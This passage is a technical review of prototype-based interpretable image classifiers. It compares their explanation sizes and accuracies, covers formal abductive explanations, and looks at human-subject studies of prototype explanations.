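For one photograph, the exclusive and best-match versions produce similarities of 5, 4 and 3, and nine of 0.4 or less. The shared version produces similarities of 5, 4, 3, 1, 0.8 and 0.6, because more species have the parts in its pool. The threshold for local size is 0.5 in all three versions.

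| Measure | Exclusive | Shared | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global size | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Local size | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Weight sparsity | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| Prototype sparsity score | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Prototypes per class score | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The shared version is best by global size and the prototype sparsity score but worst by local size and weight sparsity. The best-match and exclusive versions differ only in the last row. Local size doesn't capture this difference because it depends only on similarities, not on how the model uses them.

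Weight sparsity is the least informative measure of how much a person has to read. If each prototype counts towards exactly one of 200 species, weight sparsity is 99.5% whether the model has one prototype per species or a hundred.

### The same encoder for every model

Published accuracies for these models are hard to compare because researchers trained them in different ways. Schlinge and colleagues therefore retrained three of them with the same type of encoder, the same 7 × 7 grid and the same splits of the data, and averaged four runs. These are the results on 200 bird species and 196 car models:

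| Data | Model | Accuracy | Global size | Weight sparsity | Local size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 2,000 | 99.3% | 1,348 |
| | ProtoPNet, pruned | 69.1% | 1,892 | 99.1% | 1,262 |
| | ProtoPool | 67.3% | 205 | 96.0% | 168 |
| | PIP-Net | 74.0% | 858 | 99.3% | 68 |
| Cars | ProtoPNet | 82.6% | 1,960 | 99.4% | 1,198 |
| | ProtoPNet, pruned | 81.8% | 1,786 | 98.8% | 1,080 |
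| | ProtoPool | 83.3% | 201 | 99.3% | 170 |
| | PIP-Net | 85.8% | 514 | 99.5% | 69 |

On birds, ProtoPNet and PIP-Net had the same weight sparsity, but their local sizes differed by a factor of 20. PIP-Net was the most accurate model on both data sets and had the smallest local size, while ProtoPool had by far the smallest global size.

PIP-Net started with 2,048 prototypes, and if 99.3% of all its weights are zero, each species has non-zero weights for about 14 of them. In that case, most of the 68 prototypes in the local size are present in the picture but don't count towards the predicted species.

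PIP-Net's local size was also nearly the same, between 68 and 71, on all four data sets tested. On one of these, NICO, which has only ten kinds of animals, ProtoPool had a local size of 3.4 and PIP-Net 70.8, although their accuracies were close (89.9% and 91.4%). PIP-Net's local size probably stays near 70 because it assigns each of the 49 patches to roughly one prototype, so the count depends more on the grid than on how hard the task is.

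Pruning ProtoPNet is supposed to remove prototypes that match the background. On bird images, it removed only about 5% of them and lowered accuracy by a percentage point. Schlinge and colleagues conclude that these prototypes still mattered to the classification.

They warn that their common training procedure wasn't the best one for each model. The original papers report accuracies on birds about 8 to 13 points higher. The gap is largest for ProtoPool, which might therefore do better relative to the others with more careful training.

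### Reading ProtoSolo's table

Peng and colleagues compare ProtoSolo with nine other models, using a count they call prototype compactness. They define it as the number of prototypes needed to explain one class, but the numbers don't all fit that definition. The second column below says what each of them appears to count:

| Model | What the count covers | Count, birds | Accuracy, birds | Count, cars | Accuracy, cars |
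|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | One class | 10 | 79.2% | 10 | 86.1% |
| TesNet | One class | 10 | 83.0% | 10 | 88.5% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | One class, in parts | 54 | 83.4% | 54 | 88.6% |
| ST-ProtoPNet | One class | 10 | 83.6% | 10 | 88.7% |
| ProtoTree | One path | 8.3 | 82.2% | 8.5 | 86.6% |
| ProtoPShare | Whole pool | 400 | 74.7% | 480 | 86.4% |
| ProtoPool | Whole pool | 202 | 80.3% | 195 | 88.9% |
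| PIP-Net | One class | 12 | 82.0% | 11 | 86.5% |
| ProtoArgNet | One class | 49 | 85.4% | 49 | 89.3% |
| ProtoSolo | One class score | 1 | 74.9% | 1 | 89.5% |

Deformable ProtoPNet lets the parts of a prototype shift position. ST-ProtoPNet trains some prototypes near the boundary between classes and others far from it, and ProtoArgNet combines prototypes into larger ones.

The counts of 202 for ProtoPool and one for ProtoSolo measure different things. ProtoPool's 202 prototypes are its whole pool, which serves all 200 species, while ProtoSolo's count is the number of prototypes behind a single class score. That gives ProtoSolo the shortest explanation of a class score, but it stores 2,000 prototypes for the same species, about ten times as many as ProtoPool, which has the smallest model.

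The abstract's claim that ProtoSolo matches the best interpretable models in accuracy holds for cars, but on birds ProtoSolo is 4.3 points behind ProtoPNet and 10.5 behind ProtoArgNet. ProtoTree's bird encoder was also pretrained on iNaturalist, a large collection of nature photographs, while ProtoSolo's was pretrained on the more general ImageNet.

### What ProtoSolo gives up by dropping projection

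Peng and colleagues leave out projection because it changes the network abruptly. The prototype then remains a learned vector, and the reader sees the training picture whose encoding is nearest to it. To check whether this picture is a fair substitute, they measured the distances between prototypes and their nearest encodings:

| Model | Data | Distance without projection | Accuracy with projection | Accuracy without projection |
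|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 1.36 | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| ProtoPNet | Cars | 1.16 | 86.1% | 89.9% |
| ProtoSolo | Birds | 0.01 | 74.8% | 74.9% |
| ProtoSolo | Cars | 0.01 | 89.1% | 89.5% |

With ε at 0.0001, as in ProtoSolo, a distance of 0.01 gives a similarity of about 8.5 out of a maximum of 9.2. The displayed picture is therefore a very good match for the typical ProtoSolo prototype.

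For ProtoPNet on birds, a distance of 1.36 gives a similarity of only 0.43, whereas the woodpecker's head and wing scored 6.5 and 4.4. A picture that activates a prototype so weakly illustrates it poorly. Peng and colleagues still conclude that dropping projection preserves ProtoPNet's interpretability too, mainly because the cosine similarity between the prototypes and their nearest encodings is 0.93. This conclusion seems too generous, since ProtoPNet's similarity scores depend on distance, not angle.

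By skipping projection, ProtoSolo gives up the guarantee that every prototype encodes something in a real training picture. A reader has to trust that a given prototype is as close to its picture as the typical one. Skipping projection raises accuracy by only 0.1 points on birds and 0.4 on cars, so anyone who needs the guarantee could keep projection and lose little accuracy.

In the same table, ProtoPNet without projection was slightly more accurate on cars than ProtoSolo (89.9% compared with 89.5%), despite the claim that ProtoSolo has the highest accuracy.

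### Do fewer prototypes cost accuracy?

Peng and colleagues also changed ProtoSolo's ingredients one at a time, which gives a cleaner comparison than their main table. All these versions use projection:

| Version | Stored per class | Used per class score | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 10 | 10 | 79.2% | 86.1% |
| ProtoPNet, one per class | 1 | 1 | 72.6% | 87.7% |
| ProtoPNet, best of ten | 10 | 1 | 72.4% | 87.4% |
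| ProtoSolo | 10 | 1 | 74.8% | 89.1% |

Using one prototype per class score instead of ten lowers accuracy by almost seven points on birds but raises it slightly on cars. This may be because a grille or a badge can identify a car model on its own, whereas similar bird species often differ only in a combination of features, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

Storing ten prototypes per class and using the best one was no more accurate than storing a single one. The nine extra prototypes might still help a reader see how a species varies, but they make the model ten times larger. Peng and colleagues infer from the number of prototypes that ProtoSolo reduces cognitive complexity, but they didn't test this with readers.

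Reducing the size of the whole model seems to lower accuracy less. Willard and colleagues tuned ProtoPNet's settings automatically, once for accuracy alone and once for accuracy multiplied by a prototype score. This score is the average of the prototype sparsity score, *stability* (whether a prototype's response survives added noise) and *consistency* (whether it keeps matching the same body part). On uncropped bird photographs, the best model tuned for accuracy alone reached 86.4% accuracy. The one tuned for both reached 86.2% with 253 prototypes, or about 1.3 per species, and its prototype score was 81.4 out of 100, compared with 67.6 for the accuracy-only model. With other encoders and a more flexible type of prototype, tuning for both changed accuracy by between −1.5 and +1.3 points.

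This result also casts doubt on many of the published differences between models. Willard and colleagues found that the original ProtoPNet matched the best accuracy then known for such models once they replaced distance with cosine similarity and tuned the settings carefully. They attribute much of TesNet's advantage to cosine similarity, so TesNet's 83.0% accuracy on birds is weak evidence that orthogonal prototypes improve accuracy.

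Cropping the photographs can change which classifier is more accurate. In Meinert and colleagues' tests on cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNet was 68.6% accurate with 2,000 prototypes and ProtoPool 67.7% accurate with 205. Without cropping, ProtoPNet fell to 63.5% and ProtoPool only to 67.2%. ProtoPNet also relied more on elimination without cropping, with 0.82 negative weights for every positive one, compared with 0.16 with cropping.

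### Do shared prototypes keep one meaning?

A prototype shared by several species has to represent something they have in common, which in bird images was often the background. Schlinge and colleagues found that ProtoPool's prototypes overlapped more with the background than those of ProtoPNet or PIP-Net, and they note that species can easily share a background. ProtoPool subtracts the average, but this doesn't prevent the problem because a branch, like a wing, occupies only part of the picture.

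Sharing worked better when the classes had more obvious features in common. On NICO and on a collection of animals labelled with attributes such as stripes, ProtoPool's prototypes responded more steadily than ProtoPNet's to small changes in brightness, blur and noise. PIP-Net also shares prototypes, and its responses were the steadiest, which suggests that sharing alone doesn't make responses unsteady. Unlike ProtoPool, PIP-Net explicitly trains its prototypes to respond the same way to altered copies of a patch.

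A prototype can respond consistently and still be hard to interpret. It might always respond to heads, and so get a perfect consistency score, but respond to their colour in one species and their shape in another. A prototype shared between classes can also confuse readers because its stored picture may show a different species from the one being classified. A warbler's yellow belly can be good evidence for a yellowthroat, but the explanation should make clear that only the belly counts.

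### Large pre-trained encoders in 2026

Recent work often leaves a large pre-trained encoder unchanged and trains only a small model on top of it. *DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) does this with DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels. It selects 50 features and assigns exactly five to each class, all with the same weight. The selection favours features that correlate with their classes and penalises features that resemble one another, which encourages diversity.

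The model was 88.3% accurate on uncropped bird photographs and 94.0% accurate on cars. A linear classifier that uses all 768 of DINOv2's summary features reached 87.9% and 91.7%. The model was as accurate with 40 features and four per class as with 50 features and five per class. Forty features can form 91,390 different sets of four, more than enough to give each of 200 species its own set. Brewer's blackbird and the rusty blackbird share four of their five features. The fifth feature for Brewer's blackbird picks out the beak, which birdwatchers also use to tell the two species apart.

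This result shows that a bird species can be recognised from very few features, but not that four or five *prototypes* per class would be enough, because these features are learned detectors with a heat map on the new picture rather than stored examples. Accuracy depended much more on the encoder than on the number of features. Varying that number changed accuracy by less than one point, but replacing DINOv2 with its predecessor, DINO, lowered it to 37.1%.

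*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel et al., 2026) stays closer to ProtoPNet. It builds a shared *codebook* of vectors, or codes, by moving each one towards the patches nearest to it, without using labels or changing the encoder. A second stage learns non-negative weights from the codes to the classes. The paper's rule of thumb is ten codes per class, so the model starts as large as ProtoPNet, although one can prune it afterwards. With a ResNet-50 encoder, it was 82.5% accurate on birds and 88.2% on cars, compared with 84.5% and 89.0% for the same type of encoder without prototypes.

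ProtoQuant's main advantage is that its predictions are stable. In a test that alters parts of the picture that shouldn't matter, ProtoPNet's accuracy on birds fell by 8.2 points, while ProtoQuant's fell by 0.35 with one encoder and 1.73 with another. Freezing the encoder isn't enough to achieve this, since InfoDisent also freezes its encoder and lost 16.45 points. The highlighted regions that ProtoQuant shows the reader are less stable than its predictions. With the encoder that lost only 0.35 points, its score for shifts in the highlighted region was 20.3, not much better than ProtoPNet's 24.0. Janusz and colleagues attribute this to the methods used to draw the regions.

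In *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026), each prototype is a set of patches with no fixed arrangement, so it can follow a curved horn. The model uses DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, without changing it. The classes share one bank of prototypes, and the data determine how many patches each prototype contains. One prototype could have two patches and another twenty, so the number of prototypes alone would be a poor measure of how much a reader has to look at.

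## Whether the few prototypes shown settle the decision: abductive latent explanations

ProtoPNet's usual display of ten prototypes may not be enough to determine the label, because the prototypes it leaves out also contribute to the class scores. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) worked out how many prototypes a display needs to guarantee the label. They concluded that nearly all the usual displays are misleading for the models they trained.

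### Sufficient and minimal explanations

An *abductive explanation* is a condition that the input meets and that guarantees its label. For a picture, it is normally a set of pixels whose values guarantee the classifier's answer, whatever values the remaining pixels take. Finding such a set for a neural network requires many slow calls to a solver, and scattered pixels mean little to most people. Soria and colleagues instead state the condition in terms of prototypes and their similarities to the picture, and call the result an *abductive latent explanation*.

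An explanation is *sufficient* if every input that matches it gets the same label. The complete list of similarities is always sufficient because it determines the class scores, but at 2,000 numbers it is too long to read comfortably. Soria and colleagues therefore look for explanations that are also *subset-minimal*, meaning that no smaller part of the explanation is sufficient. A subset-minimal explanation need not be the shortest one, since a different, smaller selection of prototypes might also be sufficient.

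Whether an input matches depends on what the reader knows about the prototypes that are not shown. A prototype's *activation* is its highest similarity to any patch of the picture, and a *top-k* display shows the *k* prototypes with the highest activations. The reader learns these *k* activations and can infer that no other activation is higher than the lowest of them. An input therefore matches if it has exactly the same activations for the displayed prototypes and if its other activations are anywhere from zero up to the lowest one shown.

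One can check sufficiency by imagining the worst case. Let *c* be the predicted class, *r* a rival, *aⱼ* the activation of prototype *j* and *m* the lowest activation shown. Leaving aside any constant offsets in the class scores, *c* is safe from *r* if

Σ (*w*(*c*, *j*) − *w*(*r*, *j*)) × *aⱼ* ≥ *m* × Σ max(0, *w*(*r*, *j*) − *w*(*c*, *j*)),

where the sum on the left runs over the displayed prototypes and the one on the right over the hidden ones. The left side is the lead that the displayed prototypes give the predicted class. The right side is the most that the hidden ones could add to the rival's position. Hidden prototypes that favour the predicted class don't appear, because in the worst case their activation is zero.

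The top-k algorithm starts with the most active prototype, adds the next most active one at each step and stops when no other class could outscore the predicted one. This takes only simple arithmetic and no solver.

### Two kinds of penguin

Soria and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented classifier for emperor and royal penguins. It has five prototypes:

| Prototype | Activation | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
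|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The scores are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the model chooses royal. A top-1 display shows only the royal beak, with its activation of 8. But a picture with activations of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2 also matches this display, and it scores 137 for emperor and 115 for royal. In the worst case, the three prototypes that favour emperor all have an activation of 8, the crests are missing, and emperor wins by 216 to 120.

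The royal beak does pass the easier check of whether the model reaches the same decision using only the displayed prototypes: royal gets 80 points and emperor gets none. But that check treats the hidden prototypes as absent, and a sufficient explanation has to hold even if they are present.

Adding the next most active prototype, the emperor's neck patch, settles the label. The displayed prototypes now give royal a lead of 80 − 30 = 50. Each hidden activation can be at most 3, so the hidden prototypes can reduce that lead by at most 3 × (10 + 2) = 36, which leaves royal ahead by at least 14.

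The prototype that completes the explanation, the neck patch, is evidence for the other class, and it helps because its activation is only 3. Showing it improves the worst case by 110 points over the top-1 display. Of these, 50 come from knowing the neck patch's activation, and 60 come from the lower ceiling on the activations of the emperor's beak and the belly. Showing the crests instead would look more persuasive, because they support the royal penguin, but it would not settle the label. The reader would know only that the hidden activations are at most 8, so emperor could still win by 216 to 150.

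A display can therefore be sufficient without explaining well why the bird is a royal penguin. A reader may wonder why the display includes the emperor's neck patch. It is there because it rules out a stronger neck patch and a strong emperor's beak.

The guarantee is also narrow, because it covers only images with exactly the same displayed activations, which two real photographs will hardly ever share. With a comfortable margin, though, the activations can change somewhat without changing the decision. In the example, the royal beak's activation could fall from 8 to 6.6 before the worst case became a tie.

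### Seven data sets

Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven image collections, starting with ten prototypes per class. These are the average numbers of prototypes that the top-k algorithm needed:

| Data | Accuracy | Prototypes at the start | All predictions | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 98% | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | – |
| Stanford Cars | 90% | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
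| CIFAR-10 | 83% | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pet | 82% | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 84% | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 72% | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62% | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

A sufficient display averaged fewer than ten prototypes only on the digits. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, it contained about nine tenths of the model's prototypes.

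The formula may explain why cars need so few prototypes. Suppose each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the others. If the predicted class's ten prototypes fill the top ten places, they always settle the label. Each has an activation of at least *m*, so their lead is at least 10*m*, and a rival's ten hidden prototypes can add at most 10*m*. But if nine of the top ten belong to the predicted species and one to a similar species, and all ten activations are about equal, the lead over that species is only about 8*m*, while its nine hidden prototypes could add up to 9*m*. Bird species share many features, so prototypes of several species are probably mixed near the top of the list.

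The algorithm also has to take the prototypes in order of activation. It can't skip one that makes no difference between the leading candidates, because the skipped prototype's activation could then exceed the ceiling. Some of the 239 prototypes for an average bird may therefore be included only to lower the ceiling.

### Using the distances between prototypes

A top-k display leaves out the distances between prototypes. Suppose a patch is at a distance of 1 from prototype A, and prototype B is at a distance of 4 from A. By the *triangle inequality*, the patch must be between 3 and 5 away from B. In ProtoPNet's similarity formula, this puts its similarity to B between about 0.04 and 0.11. From the top-k display alone, a reader would know only that B's similarity is no higher than A's, which is 0.69.

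Soria and colleagues use this in a second algorithm, which builds an explanation from pairs of a patch and a prototype whose distance is known. It adds pairs until the resulting limits guarantee the label. It then tries removing each pair and keeps it only if the guarantee fails without it, so the explanation is subset-minimal with respect to these limits.

A variant combines several distances for the same patch. If a patch is 3 away from one prototype and 4 away from another, it lies on the surfaces of two spheres. If the prototypes are 5 apart, those surfaces meet in a ring of radius 2.4, and the algorithm encloses the ring in a ball of the same radius. The distance from the ball's centre to a third prototype then gives the patch's distance to that prototype to within 2.4. Each further distance either shrinks the ball or leaves its size unchanged.

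The CIFAR models have only one patch, so one can compare the lengths of the explanations directly:

| Data | Top-k | Triangle inequality | Enclosing ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 41.4 | 8.7 | 20.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 896.6 | 323.2 | 672.9 |

On CIFAR-10, about nine suitably chosen prototypes were therefore enough on average, compared with 41 for the top-k algorithm.

With a 7 × 7 grid, an explanation needs distances for all 49 patches, because a hidden prototype could match any patch the reader knows nothing about. Explanations for correctly classified birds required 671 pairs on average, compared with 217 prototypes in a top-k display. Soria and colleagues multiply the top-k figure by 49, giving 10,632, because each activation depends on every patch. This makes sense for comparing the amount of information, but a reader would still find 217 prototypes shorter than 671 pairs.

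Two entries in the results look wrong. For CIFAR-100, the adjusted top-k total should be 896.6, since there is only one patch to multiply by. The table gives 672.9, which is probably a copying error because it is lower than the averages for both correct and wrong predictions and matches the total for the enclosing ball. On MNIST, the reported 6.2 pairs for the triangle method looks too low for a grid of 16 patches, since a later paper by the same group gives one pair per patch as the minimum for such methods.

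### Do ordinary displays mislead?

The averages alone don't support the conclusion that nearly all ordinary displays leave the label undetermined. Correctly classified cars needed 12.3 prototypes on average, but the average would be the same if nine out of ten pictures needed eight prototypes and the tenth needed 51. In that case, ten prototypes would usually be enough. Justifying "nearly all" would require counting the pictures for which ten prototypes are not enough.

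*Towards Abductive Latent Explanations* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues), an earlier workshop paper from October 2025, addresses birds more directly. For a bird model with 68% accuracy, the top ten prototypes were never enough to settle the decision, so the failure of the test on birds doesn't depend on a few extreme cases. A sufficient display contained 427 prototypes on average.

The failure doesn't prove that the explanation is insufficient for real pictures, because the algorithm checks every combination of activations within the limits, whether or not a picture could produce it. If the predicted class scores highest in every combination, the explanation is certainly sufficient, but a rival may score highest only in combinations that no picture could produce. The workshop paper nevertheless claims that some inputs match the displays but get a different label. Neither paper presents such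 a picture, and the penguin counterexample is a made-up list of activations.

Some combinations of distances are geometrically impossible. With a single patch and two prototypes 4 apart, no input can be at a distance of 1 from both, but a top-k ceiling may allow it. The CIFAR-10 result suggests that much of the length of the top-k explanations comes from such impossible cases. Far fewer combinations are impossible on a 7 × 7 grid, because one patch can be close to one prototype and another patch close to the other.

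The encoder rules out more combinations, but nobody knows exactly which. The worst case for the royal beak requires two strong beaks of different species, which seems implausible on one bird but could occur in a photograph of both species together. Whether a sufficient explanation has to allow for that case depends on its use. A certification body may want protection against any possible input, whereas a birdwatcher probably just wants to know whether similar photographs get the same label. An experiment could test the latter by searching a large collection of photographs for ones that nearly match a top-ten display but get a different prediction.

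The reported lengths are therefore upper estimates of the lengths needed for real pictures. Soria and colleagues also mention errors in how standard software computes distances. These errors sometimes forced them to use wider limits and may have lengthened some explanations further.

The guarantee starts from the activations, so it doesn't cover whether the encoder detects what a prototype appears to show. If the prototype that looks like a royal beak actually responds to wet rock, the explanation can be sufficient and still mislead the reader about what the model detected.

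The workshop paper acknowledges that it would be dishonest to call an explanation with hundreds of prototypes interpretable. It attributes the length partly to ProtoPNet's latent space, where prototypes of different classes may not be clearly separated. A ten-prototype display of such a model is short because it omits information that cannot be proved irrelevant to the label.

### Long explanations as a sign of error

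Wrong predictions needed longer top-k explanations than correct ones on all six data sets with figures for both. They were 11 times as long for cars, the largest ratio, but only 1.08 times as long for CIFAR-100. With the triangle method, wrong predictions about birds and pets required every possible pair (98,000 for birds). Soria and colleagues write that the same happened with flowers, but their table gives an average of 974 out of 16,320 pairs.

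They suggest that an explanation's length could measure the model's uncertainty. A user could then have a person check any decision whose explanation exceeds some limit. This would be useful because the user doesn't yet know whether the label is right.

The connection is plausible, since a wrong label often wins by a small margin. By the formula above, a small lead is safe only when the ceiling *m* is very low, and lowering it takes many more prototypes. But then the length may add little to the gap between the two highest class scores, which is much easier to calculate. Soria and colleagues do not compare the two. They also report averages, which don't show how many correct predictions a given limit on length would flag. On CIFAR-100, the averages were 868 for correct predictions and 941 for wrong ones, so a limit might be of little use.

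### Other architectures

*Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to models that don't use straight-line distance. TesNet, for example, uses cosine similarity, which doesn't obey the triangle inequality, but the angle between two vectors does, so the method can use angles to bound the hidden similarities. The paper also covers a Gaussian version of ProtoPNet in which each prototype has its own width, so the same distance can mean a high similarity to one prototype and a low similarity to another.

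These are the average numbers of prototypes in a sufficient explanation. For the two entries marked "about", I multiplied the reported share by the number of prototypes in the model, assuming ten per breed for TesNet:

| Model and method | Flowers | Pets | Birds | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, top-k | 199 | 99 | 314 | 83.9% |
| ProtoPool, top-k | – | – | 67 | 82.5% |
| TesNet, top-k | 295 | about 16 | 58 | 86.8% |
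| Gaussian ProtoPNet, top-k | 257 | 63 | 95 | 81.4% |
| PIP-Net, top-k | 135 | 131 | 18 | 82.7% |
| PIP-Net, sparse weights | 103 | 30 | about 216 | 82.7% |

On birds, every alternative needed far fewer prototypes than ProtoPNet, and TesNet was also more accurate. A model can therefore have shorter sufficient explanations without being less accurate. But the ranking varies by data set, and TesNet needed the most prototypes on flowers. Soria and colleagues state that PIP-Net had the shortest explanations on all three data sets, but TesNet's appear to be shorter on pets, with 16 prototypes to PIP-Net's 30.

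Small differences in the table may also come from training. The ProtoPNet in the 2025 paper was 84% accurate on birds and needed 239 prototypes, while the one in the 2026 paper needed 314 at practically the same accuracy.

For PIP-Net on birds, explanations needed an average of 18 prototypes, with a standard deviation of 38. Since a count can't be negative, a few pictures with very long explanations must be raising the average, and many others need fewer than 18. This is another reason not to judge ordinary displays by averages.

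Soria and colleagues prefer to compare architectures by *relative size*, the length of an explanation divided by the greatest possible length for that method. ProtoPool does badly on birds by this measure, because its 67 prototypes are 30.5% of a small pool. But a reader has to look at all 67, whatever their share of the model, and ProtoPNet's explanation is almost five times as long. Relative size is more useful for judging how much of a model one can leave out.

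The distance-based methods often took too long. For ProtoPNet on birds, the enclosing-ball method took about 41 minutes per picture on average, compared with one second for top-k. For TesNet and the Gaussian model, the distance-based methods did not finish on birds within the time limit.

### Do sparse weights help?

Soria and colleagues designed a method that uses PIP-Net's sparse, non-negative weights. It starts with every prototype that has a non-zero weight for the predicted class, which gives that class's exact score. PIP-Net's activations can't exceed 1, so the method sets every hidden prototype's activation to 1 to calculate each rival class's highest possible score. If a rival could still win, the method adds the prototype that most lowers the strongest rival's maximum.

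Suppose the predicted species scores 4.8 from two prototypes, and a rival depends on two others with weights of 4 and 3, so it could score up to 7. If the explanation also shows that the prototype with a weight of 4 has an activation of just 0.1, the rival can score at most 3.4, which is below 4.8. Three prototypes are therefore enough to settle the label. As in the penguin example, the third prototype shows that something is largely absent.

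When there are many classes, an explanation has to exclude many rivals. The explanations contained about 30 prototypes for 37 breeds of pet, 103 for 102 kinds of flower and 216 for 200 bird species, roughly one per class. The top-k algorithm needed only 18 for birds, probably because few prototypes respond strongly to a bird picture, so the upper limit on the others' responses soon becomes very low. On pets, the sparse-weight method did much better, with 30 prototypes compared with 131.

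Soria and colleagues conclude from PIP-Net's results that models with sparse, non-negative weights are inherently better suited to formal guarantees. The evidence for this is weak, because PIP-Net also differs from the other models in its similarity scores and has 768 prototypes, compared with ProtoPNet's 2,000 on birds. No experiment varied only the sparsity of the weights. Schlinge and colleagues also found equal weight sparsity in ProtoPNet and PIP-Net when they tested them on birds, so sparsity alone is unlikely to explain a difference between 314 prototypes and 18.

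In the penguin classifier, setting both weights of the black back and white belly to zero makes the model sparser and raises royal's guaranteed lead with two prototypes shown from 14 to 20. But if only the royal beak is shown, emperor can still win by 80, so two is still the fewest prototypes that settle the decision.

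## Experiments with people: what they gain from few, short or varied examples

An explanation's examples can be enough to determine the label and still be useless to a reader who can't see what they have in common with the input. Several teams have therefore tested prototypes on people. Most asked whether participants accept the model's matches or can predict its answers. Hardly any changed only the number, length or variety of the examples.

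### Choosing the most similar restaurant review

Ming and colleagues tested ProSeNet's restaurant-review model on people without machine-learning expertise, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In each question, participants saw a new review and three prototypes, and chose the prototype with the most similar sentiment or "None of the above". One prototype was the one the model ranked closest to the review, and the other two were chosen at random from the rest.

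The researchers asked 70 questions across four questionnaires. After removing careless responses, they had about 12 valid answers per question and treated the most popular answer as correct. The model's closest prototype matched that answer in 61.8% of cases, while participants agreed with it 66.7% of the time on average.

The researchers then edited the model. Wherever its choice had lost the vote, they looked at the prototype and the reviews closest to it. If those reviews had no consistent sentiment, they deleted the prototype. If the reviews were consistent but the prototype represented them badly, they replaced it with one of those reviews. They revised 13 prototypes and removed 5. In a second round of questions, the model's choice matched the majority's in 68.2% of cases, and its accuracy on test data barely changed.

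The improvement amounts to about four questions, and Ming and colleagues report no statistical test for it. Their scores also exclude questions where "None of the above" won, meaning that people saw no good match. They report 13.1% for that answer in both rounds. If that is the share of questions it won, counting those questions as failures would lower the model's scores to about 54% and 59%.

The random alternatives also made agreement easy. Suppose half the prototypes are positive, and participants only check whether a prototype is positive or negative, like the review, and then choose at random among those that fit. If the model's choice always fits, there is a 1/4 chance that neither alternative does, a 1/2 chance that one does and a 1/4 chance that both do. Participants would then pick the model's choice with a probability of

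1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 0.58.

The observed 61.8% is therefore weak evidence that people and the model agree on anything finer than positive versus negative.

The study doesn't test simplicity, diversity or sparsity separately. Every question offered three prototypes, and the study didn't compare varied sets with repetitive ones. Participants saw each prototype in full, with capitals marking the words that the shortening step had kept, so they never compared short prototypes with long ones. The second model had fewer prototypes, but the researchers had also removed bad ones and rewritten others, so the smaller number may have had no effect.

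### Typical, unusual and random pictures

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo did vary the examples in their pilot study of MMD-critic, the method that adds criticisms to prototypes. In the part of their paper that Jitkrittum reproduces, each question showed six related kinds of animal, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and a new picture that belonged to one of them. Participants had to say which. The pictures that illustrated each kind came from one of four selections:

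| Pictures shown | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random selection | 55% | 1.31 |
| Large collection, 100 per species | 56% | 1.86 |

The first three displays contained the same number of pictures, so criticisms replaced some of the prototypes. The comparison is therefore about which examples to show. It favours a mixture of typical and unusual ones, although participants took about a third longer with the mixture than with prototypes alone. One participant said that the criticisms made it easier to find the defining features in the prototypes.

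Comparing the last two rows comes closer to isolating the effect of the number of examples, because a random selection should look much like the large collection, only smaller. Participants took 42% longer with the large collection and were no more accurate.

But only four people took part, all men, and the researchers' own slides list three. Each person answered 18 questions that counted, so there were about 18 answers per display. The advantage of adding criticisms was roughly two answers. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo call the study preliminary and say they intend to run a larger one.

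A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that participants might have done just as well with randomly chosen criticisms. A fifth display, with prototypes and other pictures chosen at random, would have tested this. If it had worked equally well, any less typical pictures would help, and MMD-critic's formula for finding badly represented cases would add nothing for the reader.

### Do people see the similarity?

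Image models with prototypical parts explain a prediction by presenting a region of the new picture as similar to a region of a stored one. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether these regions look alike for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, as part of 19 studies with 50 participants each. In the main task, participants saw a photograph of a bird with four predictions, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct prediction. The researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

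On pictures that the models had classified correctly, participants chose the right prediction 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. Guessing would give 25%. With Grad-CAM, which highlights influential regions and shows no examples, they were right 71.2% of the time.

In another task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they believed it. With ProtoPNet, they believed 73.2% of the correct predictions but also 53.6% of the wrong ones. With ProtoTree, the figures were 66.0% and 62.8%. Poché and colleagues mention user studies in which similar examples convinced people more than other explanations did. But it's doubtful that convincing people is a merit if they also believe most of the wrong predictions.

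Participants also rated how similar the matched regions looked. For ProtoTree, their ratings had practically no correlation with the model's similarity scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52 in the two tasks, neither statistically significant. Kim, Meister and colleagues conclude that both models' measures of similarity differ from people's judgments.

For ProtoPNet, this conclusion is less certain than it sounds. A *negative* correlation counts as agreement here, perhaps because the ratings were compared with rank numbers, where 1 is the closest match. The reported p-values match a sample of ten data points. With so few, even a correlation of −0.52 isn't significant, so the test could easily have missed a real relationship.

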